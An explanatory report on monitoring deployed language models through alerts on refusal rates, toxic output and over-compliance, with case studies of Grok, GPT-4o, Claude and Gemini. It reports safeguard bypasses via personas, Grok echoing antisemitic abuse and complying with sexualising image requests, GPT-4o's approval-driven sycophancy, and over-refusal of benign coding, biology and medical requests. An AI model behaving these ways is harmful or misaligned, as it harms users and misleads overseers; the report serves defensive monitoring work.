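# Automated alerts on unusual refusal rates and bursts of toxic output in deployed language models

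## What do these alerts watch, and who runs them?

Companies and public bodies offer language models, which are programs that generate text in reply to text, to the public as chatbots, customer-service assistants and writing tools. A busy service sends out far more replies than its staff could read. Software can instead count certain kinds of reply and raise an alert when a count departs from its usual level. These alerts track how often the model refuses a request, produces abusive text, or complies with a request it should have refused.

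*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) treats the monitoring of deployed models as statistical process control, a method from industrial statistics that factories use to detect when a machine has drifted out of adjustment. Under this approach, the operator checks whether the system's behavior has changed rather than whether a given answer is good.

### The path of a request

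Suppose a customer types a question into a phone company's chat window. The company's program adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the customer does not see ("answer questions about our tariffs, and be polite"). An input filter then checks the text, usually with a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories such as hate or violence. If the classifier's score is high enough, the filter blocks the request and the language model never runs. Otherwise the model writes a reply, and an output filter checks it before the customer sees it or while the words are still arriving. Microsoft says its Azure OpenAI service runs both the prompt and the model's completion through a set of classifiers. The program then logs the time, the model version, the request, the reply and any label from the filters.

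Each count comes from a different point on this path. Blocks are easy to count because the filters record them. A refusal in the model's own words is ordinary text, so the operator has to run a detector (any program that labels text automatically) over the logged replies to find it. Abusive text also needs a detector, which measures what the model wrote if it runs before the output filter and what customers read if it runs after. To count requests that the model should have declined, the operator has to compare the request and the reply with the service's policy.

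Refusals are easy to miss. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for programmers who use the company's Claude models, lists three forms. A classifier can stop a reply midway, and the response then carries a refusal marker and a policy category such as "cyber". A failed input check returns an error code. The model can also decline in prose, which looks to a program like any other answer. Even a refusal with a marker arrives under status code 200, the web's code for success, so an operator who watches only the error rate will miss it. Anthropic therefore advises customers to track refusals separately.

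The same guide recommends fallback, sending a refused request to another, usually less capable, model. If a deployer counts only the refusals that users see, fallback will also lower the measured refusal rate from the day it goes live, even though the first model refuses as often as before.

### Refusal, over-refusal, toxic output, over-compliance

A *refusal* is a reply in which the model, or a filter in front of it, declines all or part of a request. For example, an assistant might say it cannot help when a user asks for an email that will trick pensioners out of their bank details. The *refusal rate* is the number of refusals divided by the total number of replies in a stated period. A user-submitted entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI metrics defines it in much the same way, as rejected queries divided by total queries, but for evaluations, where the tester chooses the queries. In live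 traffic, the rate can change because users send different queries, even if the model stays the same.

*Over-refusal* means declining a request that the service's own policy allows, as when a pharmacy's assistant won't state the maximum daily dose printed on a packet of painkillers. *Over-compliance* is the opposite error, answering or going along with a request that the policy says the model should decline or challenge, such as writing a fraudulent email or agreeing with a patient who proposes to stop taking prescribed heart medicine. *RISA* (2026), which describes a method for correcting refusals in a running service, uses "under-refusal" for the narrower case in which a model answers a harmful prompt.

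*Toxic output* is text from the model that a stated policy defines as hateful, harassing, threatening or abusive, such as a racial insult from a shopping assistant in reply to a complaint. It overlaps with over-compliance when the user asked for the abuse, but the two can also occur separately. xAI's Grok posted antisemitic remarks in July 2025, while the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 was excessively flattering and agreeable but rarely rude.

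Researchers who test models on prepared prompts can measure the two refusal errors separately. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) sorts replies into refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance, then computes an over-refusal rate among benign prompts and a harmful compliance rate among toxic ones. It uses both rates because counting refusals alone cannot distinguish a well-calibrated model from one that stays safe by refusing far too much. In a live service, users do not mark their requests as benign or toxic. The overall refusal rate is quick and easy to compute, but it mixes correct refusals with mistaken ones.

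### The example service

A fictional service with invented, round numbers illustrates the mixing. The *example service* sends 2,000 replies an hour, one per request, and refuses 2% of requests, or 40 an hour. One request in 100 is harmful, meaning the policy says to decline it, and the service refuses 90% of those. One reply in 10,000 is truly toxic.

In an average hour, then, 20 requests are harmful. The service refuses 18 of them and answers 2. The other 22 refusals must fall on the 1,980 requests that the policy allows, so more than half of all refusals are over-refusals, although the service refuses only about 1.1% of allowed requests. In general,

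refusal rate = h × c + (1 − h) × o

where h is the harmful share of requests, c the share of harmful requests that the service refuses, and o the share of allowed requests that it refuses. For the example service this is 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.011, or about 0.02. Toxic replies come to 0.2 an hour, roughly one every five hours.

Any of the three quantities can move the total, and quite different events can move it to the same place.

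| What happens | Harmful requests refused | Allowed requests refused | All refusals per hour | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal hour | 18 | 22 | 40 | 2 |
| Attackers double the harmful requests | 36 | 22 | 58 | 4 |
| A filter fault raises refusals of allowed requests to 2% | 18 | 40 | 58 | 2 |
| Better judgement cuts refusals of allowed requests to 0.2% | 18 | 4 | 22 | 2 |
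| Safeguards fail completely | 0 | 22 | 22 | 20 |

An operator who sees 58 refusals may be dealing with an attack or a broken filter, while one who sees 22 may be having an unusually good week or have no safeguards. Alerts should therefore cover both rises and falls in refusals, and a person has to read a sample of replies before deciding what a change means.

A rise in refusals can also come from ordinary users. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied logs from WildChat, a free public chatbot whose users agreed to the release of their conversations. Among requests that a moderation tool scored as at least slightly risky, the refusal rate for one fixed version of GPT-4 Turbo rose from 8.4% in November 2023 to 25.4% in March 2024. Adding the date to a statistical model that predicts refusals from the content of the request hardly improved its predictions. People had probably begun to ask for different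 things, though this is not certain, because the content of requests can partly stand in for the date.

Excess refusals can also hurt the operator by discouraging users from continuing a conversation. Kireyev studied 13 combinations of model and user population that had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal significantly lowered the chance that the user would send another message, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

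### From one reply to a rate

A filter checks one request or reply at a time, so it treats the first abusive message of the day the same as the four-hundredth. A rate alert doesn't act on individual replies, but fires when the rate across many requests or replies is unusual. The two can fail separately. If a filter wrongly blocks the same share of good requests every day, that steady error will never trigger a rate alert. A rate alert can also fire in an hour when every block was correct.

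Commercial tools let customers set alerts on counts of filtered requests. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock Guardrails using CloudWatch metrics* lists a counter called InvocationsIntervened, which records how many requests the filters acted on, and another that counts all requests. AWS also explains how customers can attach an alarm to InvocationsIntervened by choosing a condition and an action, such as notifying staff.

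The *baseline* is the rate, with its usual variation, that the operator expects when nothing has changed. Variation is unavoidable, partly because the models are random. In Kireyev's data, one request for a cartoon plot appeared word for word in ten conversations, and the same model refused it nine times and wrote the plot once. The *window* is the period over which the software counts. The *threshold* is the value that triggers the alert, and *detection delay* is the time between a change and its alert. A *false alarm* is an alert that fires when the behaviour it is meant to detect has not changed. An alert on the WildChat refusals would therefore probably have been a false alarm for someone watching for changes in the model, but a correct alert for someone watching for changes in what users ask.

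Xie describes the arrangement as a stopping rule that computes a statistic W from all the scores so far and raises the alarm the first time W exceeds a threshold b. The operator sets b high enough to keep false alarms rare, but a higher b usually means a longer delay in detecting a real change.

Suppose the example service alerts on more than 60 refusals in an hour, and at 14:10 a filter fault pushes refusals from 40 to 100 an hour. If the software counts by the clock hour, it will count about 90 refusals at 15:00 and send the alert 50 minutes after the fault. Elastic's *Unusual High Confidence Content Filter Blocks Detected*, a ready-made rule from a security software company, runs every 10 minutes and looks back over the last 60. On that schedule, the example service would count about 50 refusals at 14:20, 60 at 14:30 and 70 at 14:40, so the alert would fire after 30 minutes. Toxic output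 needs different treatment because, with an expected count of 0.2 an hour, most hours contain none and two in one hour would be unusual.

### What providers and deployers can see

The *provider* is the company that runs the model, and the *deployer* is the organisation that builds a service on it. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT. Many deployers instead rent a model through an API, an interface that lets their program send text and receive text back. Kireyev describes consumer platforms in this position, which hold their users' conversation logs but cannot adjust how readily the model refuses.

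Nobody has settled which of the two should do the monitoring. For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US standards institute NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected views at three workshops with more than 250 participants. Participants were still asking who is responsible and whether anyone had established baselines. They also wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. Monitoring is also difficult because each party has only part of the information, a point Rao and colleagues take from earlier work.

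A provider can see traffic from all its customers, the scores of its own classifiers and the model's internal states. *RISA* uses these states to catch wrong refusals, so only an organisation that hosts the model can run it. Some providers already act on patterns across a customer's traffic. OpenAI applies safeguards when suspicious cybersecurity activity from one organisation passes defined thresholds, and its *Cyber Safety* describes monitors that sent high-risk requests for one coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, to a less capable one. The provider does not necessarily know the deployer's policy. For example, a crime-fiction app and a children's homework helper may send the same request, which only the homework helper's deployer wants refused.

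The deployer knows its policy, its system prompt and its users' complaints. It also sees whatever the provider chooses to share. Microsoft gives Azure customers a dashboard that shows the number and rate of blocked requests over time, broken down into hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence, along with the severity of all flagged content. If the deployer sends user identifiers, the dashboard can also list possibly abusive users. However, these figures cover only filter activity, so they don't include refusals that the model writes in its own words.

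Deployers can see the least when the provider changes something. Some model versions have dated names, so a deployer who requests a version by its dated name at least knows when it is switching to another. Refusal rates can differ greatly between versions. Among the riskiest tenth of requests in Kireyev's data, the March 2023 release of GPT-4 refused 11%, the November 2023 release 42% and the January 2024 release 26%. A deployer who switches between them needs a new baseline. Other names are undated aliases, and Kireyev notes that the version behind such an alias can change over time. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, for instance, kept the same name.

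Filters can also change while the model name stays the same. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Claude Fable 5 models and has kept revising the safeguards since launch. For its Opus 5 models, it is tuning the classifiers to block fewer legitimate requests and is taking account of "account trust signals", so two deployers could conceivably get different treatment for the same text. Fable 5's safeguards for requests flagged as frontier language-model development were originally hidden, a choice Anthropic later called "the wrong tradeoff". The programmer Simon Willison quotes its announcement that these requests would from then on visibly fall back to an older model, with a reason returned through the API. Before that change, deployers had no marker to count for these requests and could have noticed the intervention only from the replies themselves.

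*Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (Lee, 2026), a post on Microsoft's support forum by an engineer at LG Electronics, describes a shift in filtering from the deployer's side. Requests that Azure's filter had blocked as highly violent were now passing with a "low" label, and Lee reported no change to LG's own settings. One of the requests, in Korean, only asked for the latest IT news. Lee asked whether the filter had become more accurate, lost sensitivity or had a temporary fault. Greater accuracy would explain why the IT news request passed, but so would lost sensitivity. A Microsoft moderator closed the case a week later, after advice on filter settings, and the thread does not establish that Microsoft had changed anything. Lee was comparing individual prompts from before and after the shift. A daily block rate and a dated record of LG's settings would have helped narrow down when the shift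 happened and whether LG had changed anything at the same time.

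## Which past incidents show what an alert must catch?

The LG engineer who saw Azure's filter loosen never found out why. Other incidents are better documented because the company responsible later published an explanation with dates. Those dates help show which count would have changed and how much time an alert might have saved.

### Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly when users of the social network X tag it in a thread. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated a program upstream of the model. According to the company statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update mistakenly restored a set of discarded instructions. The next day Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler", and made some Nazi references unprompted. xAI switched off Grok's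 replies on X at about 3:13 p.m. on 8 July, 16 hours after the update. The underlying language model did not change, so a log of model versions would have shown no change.

To find the cause, xAI's engineers ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see what changed. They concluded that three lines were responsible. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend the politically correct, another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. With these lines in place, Grok tended to echo whatever a thread already contained, including hate speech. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in 182,707 Grok threads from March to early October 2025. Users got past Grok's safeguards without any elaborate technical attack, by giving it a persona or setting a tone for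 it to mirror.

Users changed their behaviour as well. Gizmodo reproduced a post stamped 12:25 p.m. on 8 July in which a user asked Grok for more examples like its earlier remark about a Jewish surname, and reported that Grok's extremism had inspired others to keep it going. xAI gave "increased abusive usage" as the reason for switching Grok off. The toxic rate probably rose both because Grok had become more likely to echo abuse and because more people were sending it abuse. A count of toxic replies would combine these two effects, and a separate count of hostile requests would help to tell them apart.

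xAI published no counts to show how large the signal would have been, but the example service gives a sense of scale. In 16 hours it sends 32,000 replies, of which about three are normally toxic. If a similar fault made one reply in 1,000 toxic, there would be 32 toxic replies, or two an hour. That is about ten times the normal rate, but a member of staff who read a few dozen replies at random would probably find nothing wrong.

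It is not entirely clear who noticed the problem first. xAI later said that it "observed undesired responses" on the morning of 8 July and began investigating immediately, but did not say whether a monitor, an employee or a complaint had alerted it. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) quotes the company's statement from that evening, which said it had acted "since being made aware of the content" and thanked X's users for helping it to identify problems quickly. This suggests that users, rather than an alert, found the problem. By xAI's own account, Grok kept replying for more than three hours after staff had seen the problem, so faster detection alone would not have stopped the posts.

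The time of onset is also somewhat uncertain. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, notes that over the 4 July weekend xAI had added a public instruction telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". An hourly count of toxic replies from 4 July onwards would show whether the rate had begun to climb before the 7 July update. Migliarini and colleagues' collection covers those days and could support an outside estimate, but it would miss any posts deleted before the researchers gathered their data. CBS News reported that the Grok team deleted several of the antisemitic posts the same day.

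Two earlier Grok incidents that Czopek describes might not have set off a toxicity alert. In May 2025, after what xAI called an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball, animals or taxes. The reply Czopek quotes was irrelevant and dwelt on a false claim, but it abused nobody. An alert that counted unusual phrases could have caught this. In February of that year, Grok had instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. These instructions might not have changed the rate of refusals or toxic replies. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, said the company reversed the change "as soon as it was pointed out by the users".

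### Grok's sexualised images, from December 2025

In December 2025 xAI gave Grok the ability to edit images on X, and users began asking it to undress or sexualise people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced millions of sexualised images of real people in the following weeks, some of them depicting minors. In early 2026 the European Commission opened a formal investigation of X. An alert for this kind of incident would need to count over-compliance, because the definition of toxic output above covers only text.

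In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) give an independent count for a slightly later period. They sampled Grok's public replies from 19 February to 27 March 2026 and gathered about two million conversations, 51,477 of which included an image made by Grok. They used an open-source model to compare the images before and after Grok's edits in the 50,041 conversations whose images they could still retrieve. The model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user had asked for sexualised imagery of a real person and Grok had complied. Human annotation reduced the estimate to about 1,500 conversations, or 2.94% to 3.05% of those analysed. The true share could be somewhat higher, because X may have removed some of the missing images for breaking its rules.

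Whether 3% would show up on a chart depends on which conversations the operator includes in the total. Only about one conversation in 40 contained an image by Grok, so the same 1,500 cases make up less than 0.1% of all the conversations that Fontana and colleagues collected. An alert on all of Grok's traffic could easily miss a problem of that size, while an alert on image replies alone would be much more likely to catch it.

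Fontana and colleagues also found that the images persisted throughout the five weeks they studied. An alert that learns what is normal from recent data can miss a problem that lasts this long. If xAI had set a baseline in February 2026, 3% would have counted as normal and would not have triggered the alert. To catch this, an operator needs a baseline from before the feature launched, or a fixed limit.

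Users' requests to Grok were often indirect. About 60% of the abusive conversations included a request for more revealing clothing or poses, 54% a request to change someone into a sexualised outfit, and 42% a request to remove clothing or increase nudity. A conversation could include more than one of these. A detector that looked only for requests to undress someone would have missed many cases.

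Most of what the public first learned came from journalists and non-profit groups. No clear date for a fix is available either. xAI limited image generation to a paid tier, but an audit of 43 incidents, cited by Fontana and colleagues, concluded that this made money from the feature without addressing the risk.

### GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, caused a different kind of over-compliance, called sycophancy. Besides flattering users, the model endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence almost day by day:

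- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI starts to roll out the update.
- **Friday 25 April:** the rollout is complete.
- **Saturday and Sunday:** staff monitor early usage and "internal signals, including user feedback". By Sunday they are sure that something is wrong, and late that night they change the system prompt to reduce the damage.
- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI begins a rollback, a return to the previous version, which takes about 24 hours.

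Users had the new model for roughly three days before the first fix and five before OpenAI fully restored the old one. That was faster than in some cases below, but OpenAI was already watching this launch.

The problem came from several training changes that OpenAI had combined, each of which looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

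OpenAI's checks before launch did not catch the model's sycophancy. Most results looked good in its offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared prompts before release, but none of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give the new model to a small group of users and compare their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. The A/B tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback used in training, so a model that had learned to win approval could be expected to do well on them.

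Before launch, some expert testers inside OpenAI said that the model "felt" slightly off, but no measurement supported their impression. OpenAI released the model anyway because the numbers were favourable, a decision it later called wrong.

Alerts on refusal rates or toxic output would probably have missed OpenAI's sycophancy incident, because refusals had no particular reason to rise and warm praise doesn't register as toxic text. Measured user satisfaction might even have improved. The operator would have needed to count replies that agreed with something the model should have challenged, either in live traffic or on a probe set (a fixed list of test requests sent on a schedule). OpenAI later said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and would let behavioural problems block a release.

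### Anthropic's overlapping faults, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has twice published a postmortem after users complained that Claude had got worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* appeared in September 2025, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, about Anthropic's programming assistant, appeared in April 2026. Both times, the company found three separate causes with overlapping effects.

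| Cause | Start | Repair | Affected traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | From 4 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Wrong settings that corrupted some replies | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's own API |
| Fault in the step that picks the next word | 25–26 August 2025 | 4 and 12 September | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests |
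| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, mainly in Claude Code |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| Prompt telling the model to be brief | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

These faults lowered the quality of Claude's answers. It wrote worse code, forgot what it was doing or put a Thai word in an English answer. Neither postmortem reports a change in refusals or toxic output. But the same servers, settings and prompts also affect how a model refuses, so a similar fault could plausibly change refusals and would be just as hard to find.

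Suppose the routing error sent 0.8% of the example service's requests, or 16 an hour, to faulty servers that refused 10% of requests instead of 2%. The service would refuse about 41 requests an hour instead of 40, which nobody would notice. Even if the faulty servers refused everything, the total would be about 56, still below the example service's threshold of more than 60. If the error affected 16% of requests and the faulty servers refused 10% of them, the total would reach about 66 and the alert would fire. At Anthropic, the rise from the smaller share toward the larger began after 24 days, when a routine change to load balancing (the way a system spreads requests across its servers) sent more traffic to the wrong servers.

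Separate counts for each group of servers would have exposed such a fault much earlier, because the rate on the bad group would be five times normal from the first day. The misrouted share also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Some users were much worse off than these averages suggest, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server was likely to return to it with the next message. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. A refusal fault with this pattern would affect some customers repeatedly while most saw nothing.

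Users began reporting problems in early August 2025, and Anthropic opened its investigation in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. Anthropic gave several reasons for the delay. Its evaluation scores varied so much from run to run that a real decline was hard to see, and the evaluations missed some faults because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not connect them with the load-balancing change made that day.

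Privacy rules need not delay an alert on refusals, because a program can count refusal markers in every reply without anyone reading the conversations. They could still delay the diagnosis, since somebody has to read examples to learn why the model refused. Linking a jump in complaints to a change in the system is no easier for refusals than for quality, but an operator has a better chance if they plot refusals by the hour and mark every change to a model, server or prompt on the same chart. One of the 2025 faults produced characters from the wrong script, which software could count directly, and Anthropic has since added a test for these to its release process.

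The second postmortem suggests that the problem is hard to solve. Anthropic began investigating reports in early March 2026 but at first could not distinguish them from ordinary complaints, and neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the faults. Two unrelated experiments hid the deletion bug from its engineers, who needed more than a week to find the cause. The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found a 3% drop on one evaluation only later, when it ran a broader set and removed lines of the prompt one at a time. The company said that users who sent in reports or posted reproducible examples made the fixes possible.

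### Claude Fable 5's filters, June to August 2026

Anthropic deliberately changed the counts that an alert would track when it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). Anthropic's own apps sent flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that it had tuned the classifiers cautiously, that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

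A share of sessions is different from a refusal rate. If a classifier flags the second request in five of 100 sessions, each ten requests long, it flags 5% of sessions but only 0.5% of requests. The fallback model could also write 4.5% of the replies. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that a conversation in its apps stays with the fallback model after a switch unless the user changes it back. An operator who compares one of these figures with a baseline in another unit will see a change that did not happen.

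Rates also varied widely by topic, which the average did not show. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, collected results from independent testers in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Fable 5 fell back to another model on about 8% of tasks in one broad index, and refused or handed over about 35% in a test of long professional tasks. Another tester found that it refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Test questions are harder and more technical than ordinary traffic, so these rates are a poor guide to what the average user saw, but a biology tutoring service could have had a similarly high share of its questions refused. The testers also had trouble counting the switches between models because Claude Code recorded each one in a separate log event. Anyone who read only the answers would have credited them all to Fable 5.

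The figures became unusable for another reason three days after launch, on 12 June, when the US government placed export controls on the model. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. The order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made the model identify software vulnerabilities. The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier also flagged more benign requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not say how many more.

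A company that had built a programming tool on Fable 5 could have seen this as a jump in refusals, measured against a baseline of only three days. Most of those would have been over-refusals even under Anthropic's own policy, which lists debugging and secure coding as benign uses that the classifiers are not meant to block. Anthropic accepted such errors as part of a "safety margin", which means blocking some probably harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

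In August, fallbacks fell when Anthropic narrowed its biology filter. The company had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked so that people in other fields could use the model while it refined the filter. It then rewrote the rules that define forbidden biology and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. Questions about symptoms or lab results now mostly went through, while virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, by then to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic updated its own apps and platform on 6 August, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to follow, so two deployers using the same model could have seen the drop on different dates.

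If ten of the example service's 40 hourly refusals concerned biology, a cut of this size would leave one or two, and the total would fall only to about 31 or 32. An alert on biology refusals would surely fire, and correctly, since the behaviour had changed. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests. A deployer would have to check the same thing on its own traffic, because a broken filter would also lower the count.

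Anthropic's initially hidden safeguard for requests about building frontier language models would not have shown up in counts of refusals or toxic outputs. Anthropic planned to weaken Fable 5's answers to these requests by methods such as altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings, and expected this to affect 0.03% of developers. The developer Ready (2026) drew attention to the plan on launch day in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, after reading the model's documentation. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported the company's reversal one day later, after researchers and developers had accused it of "secret sabotage".

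A filter on Google's Gemini apparently tightened by accident. After the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, the Australian developer Jack Darcy found that the settings that let customers relax the model's safety filters seemed to have no effect. Techzine's *Google’s new AI model harms victim support* reports that this disrupted apps for people who had experienced sexual violence and need to be able to write about it. Blocks on such an app would have risen sharply, but the app's traffic is probably too small to have moved Google's overall rate.

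### Who noticed first?

| Incident | From onset to repair | First to notice, as far as the accounts show | Count most likely to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's antisemitic posts | 16 hours | Probably users | Toxic replies |
| Grok's sexualised images | No clear end | Journalists and campaigners | Over-compliance in image requests |
| GPT-4o's flattery | About 5 days | Some testers before launch, then staff and users | Over-compliance |
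| Claude faults, 2025 | 8 days to 6 weeks | Users | Quality measures |
| Claude Code faults, 2026 | 4 to 34 days | Users | Quality measures |
| Fable 5's filters | Deliberate changes | Anthropic, which announced them | Refusals and fallbacks by topic |

None of the providers in these cases describes an automatic alert that fired and led staff to the problem. OpenAI comes closest when it mentions "internal signals", which it does not specify. xAI said that technical staff monitored Grok's behaviour and that it added further "observability systems" after the July incident, but it did not say what the monitoring or the new systems measured. Anthropic said in 2025 that it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, which suggests it had not been doing so.

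The companies also left out the numbers an outsider would need to test an alert against these incidents. xAI did not publish how many toxic replies Grok wrote on 8 July or on a normal day, and OpenAI gave no rate of sycophantic replies before or after its update. Anthropic published the share of requests that its routing error affected, but not how often those requests went visibly wrong. Without a baseline and an hourly count, outsiders cannot tell whether or when an alert with a given threshold would have fired.

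Published incidents show what alerts have missed, but they are a poor guide to how often alerts work, because companies tend to explain a failure in public when the public has already noticed it. If an alert catches a bad prompt after 20 minutes and an engineer reverses the change, the company may never write about it.

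## How is a refusal recognised and counted?

To count refusals by the hour, an operator must first decide which replies are refusals. Its software can search each reply for certain phrases, pass the reply to a classifier or a judging model (a language model instructed to label text), or read a marker that the provider attaches.

### Matching phrases

The simplest detector looks for fixed phrases such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI". Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, tested a list of 31 such phrases on 200 replies from 32 models asked to design toxins. Two people labelled the same replies by hand. The list rarely flagged an answer as a refusal, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models declined in indirect language.

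The accuracy of phrase matching depends on the models and the requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) tested it on replies to XSTest, a benchmark built around harmless requests that sound dangerous. Phrase matching agreed with human labels on 90.0% of those replies, compared with 77.5% in Quan and colleagues' sample.

Phrase lists also go out of date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 apologised in 0–4%. If a detector relied mainly on apologies, the measured refusal rate would fall sharply when a service switched from an old model to a new one, even if both declined the same requests.

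A list of refusal phrases works best when the deployer controls the wording. If the system prompt tells a phone company's assistant to decline with "I can only help with questions about your contract", a search for that sentence will find most refusals. A general list could do badly on the same service, because the assistant also writes "I'm sorry" when it apologises for a late delivery.

### Classifiers and judging models

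A trained classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can recognise refusals that contain none of the listed phrases. On the XSTest replies, an open classifier called WildGuard agreed with the human labels 96.3% of the time. The human annotators agreed with one another on 90–95% of replies, so there is little room to do better. Quan and colleagues compared their phrase list with a small model trained to spot refusals and with GPT-4o, which had only written instructions:

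| Detector | Share of refusals found | Share of its flags that were right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of 31 phrases | 56.4% | 93.0% | 77.5% |
| Small trained model | 92.6% | 87.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 89.4% | 97.7% | 94.0% |

Quan and colleagues chose the small model because it ran on a single graphics processor at negligible cost, whereas they would have had to pay for each of about 20,000 calls to GPT-4o. The example service would need 48,000 calls a day. Its operator could run a cheap classifier on every reply and send only a sample to a judging model.

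Nearly half the replies in that sample were refusals. When only 2% of replies are refusals, false positives make up a much larger share of the flagged replies, so a raw count needs correcting for detector error.

*Measuring What Matters* (2025), a guide to testing real applications, warns that the open classifiers were trained on generic data and may miss the way a particular application refuses. A judging model is more flexible because the operator can put the service's own definition of a refusal in its instructions. In Li and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 matched the agreed human label on 95 of 100 replies when sorting them into full, partial and non-compliance. It also refused to label 0.5% of the replies because of their content. An operator should record these as missing labels and track how many there are, since the number could rise at the same time as harmful traffic.

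Detectors can be much worse in languages they don't cover. In *AfriGuard* (2026), a detector trained on African languages had an F1 score over 90, while an existing multilingual detector that had not covered those languages scored under 70. F1 combines the two error rates, and a perfect detector scores 100.

*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) checked a judging model in five Indian languages by having native speakers review 320 labels in each. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was between 0.85 and 0.91 in four of the languages but only 0.56 in Telugu, where the speakers rejected 68 labels. Four prompts accounted for 46 of those rejections, so reading the disputed replies would have quickly exposed most of the problem. Comparing the model with a second judging model would not have exposed it, because the two models agreed closely in all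 five languages. An operator therefore needs some labels from speakers of each language it serves.

Refusal rates also vary by language. In *HealMed* (2026), GPT-4o refused none of 400 open-ended medical questions in English or German, but six in Swahili and eight in Zulu. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) found larger gaps when models had to rewrite hateful text politely. Gemma2 9B wrongly refused more than 40% of the Spanish requests, while GPT-4o-mini refused 0.44% of the Chinese ones. The texts differed between languages, so language alone may not explain the gaps. Even so, an influx of Spanish-speaking users could raise a service's overall refusal rate.

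### Signals from the provider

Anthropic's API gives each reply a stop reason, a field that records why the text ended. The value "end_turn" means that Claude finished normally, and "refusal" means that a safety classifier declined the request. As Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains, a second field called "category" then gives the policy area:

- **cyber:** help with malware or with attacks on computer systems
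- **bio:** biological harm, such as dangerous laboratory methods
- **frontier_llm:** development of competing AI models
- **reasoning_extraction:** attempts to make the model write out its internal reasoning
- **general_harms:** other areas of the usage policy

The category can also be empty, a normal and permanent value for refusals that fit none of the five named categories, so a program that adds up only the named ones will undercount refusals. Anthropic also supplies a written explanation, but says the wording is not stable, so programs should count the category instead.

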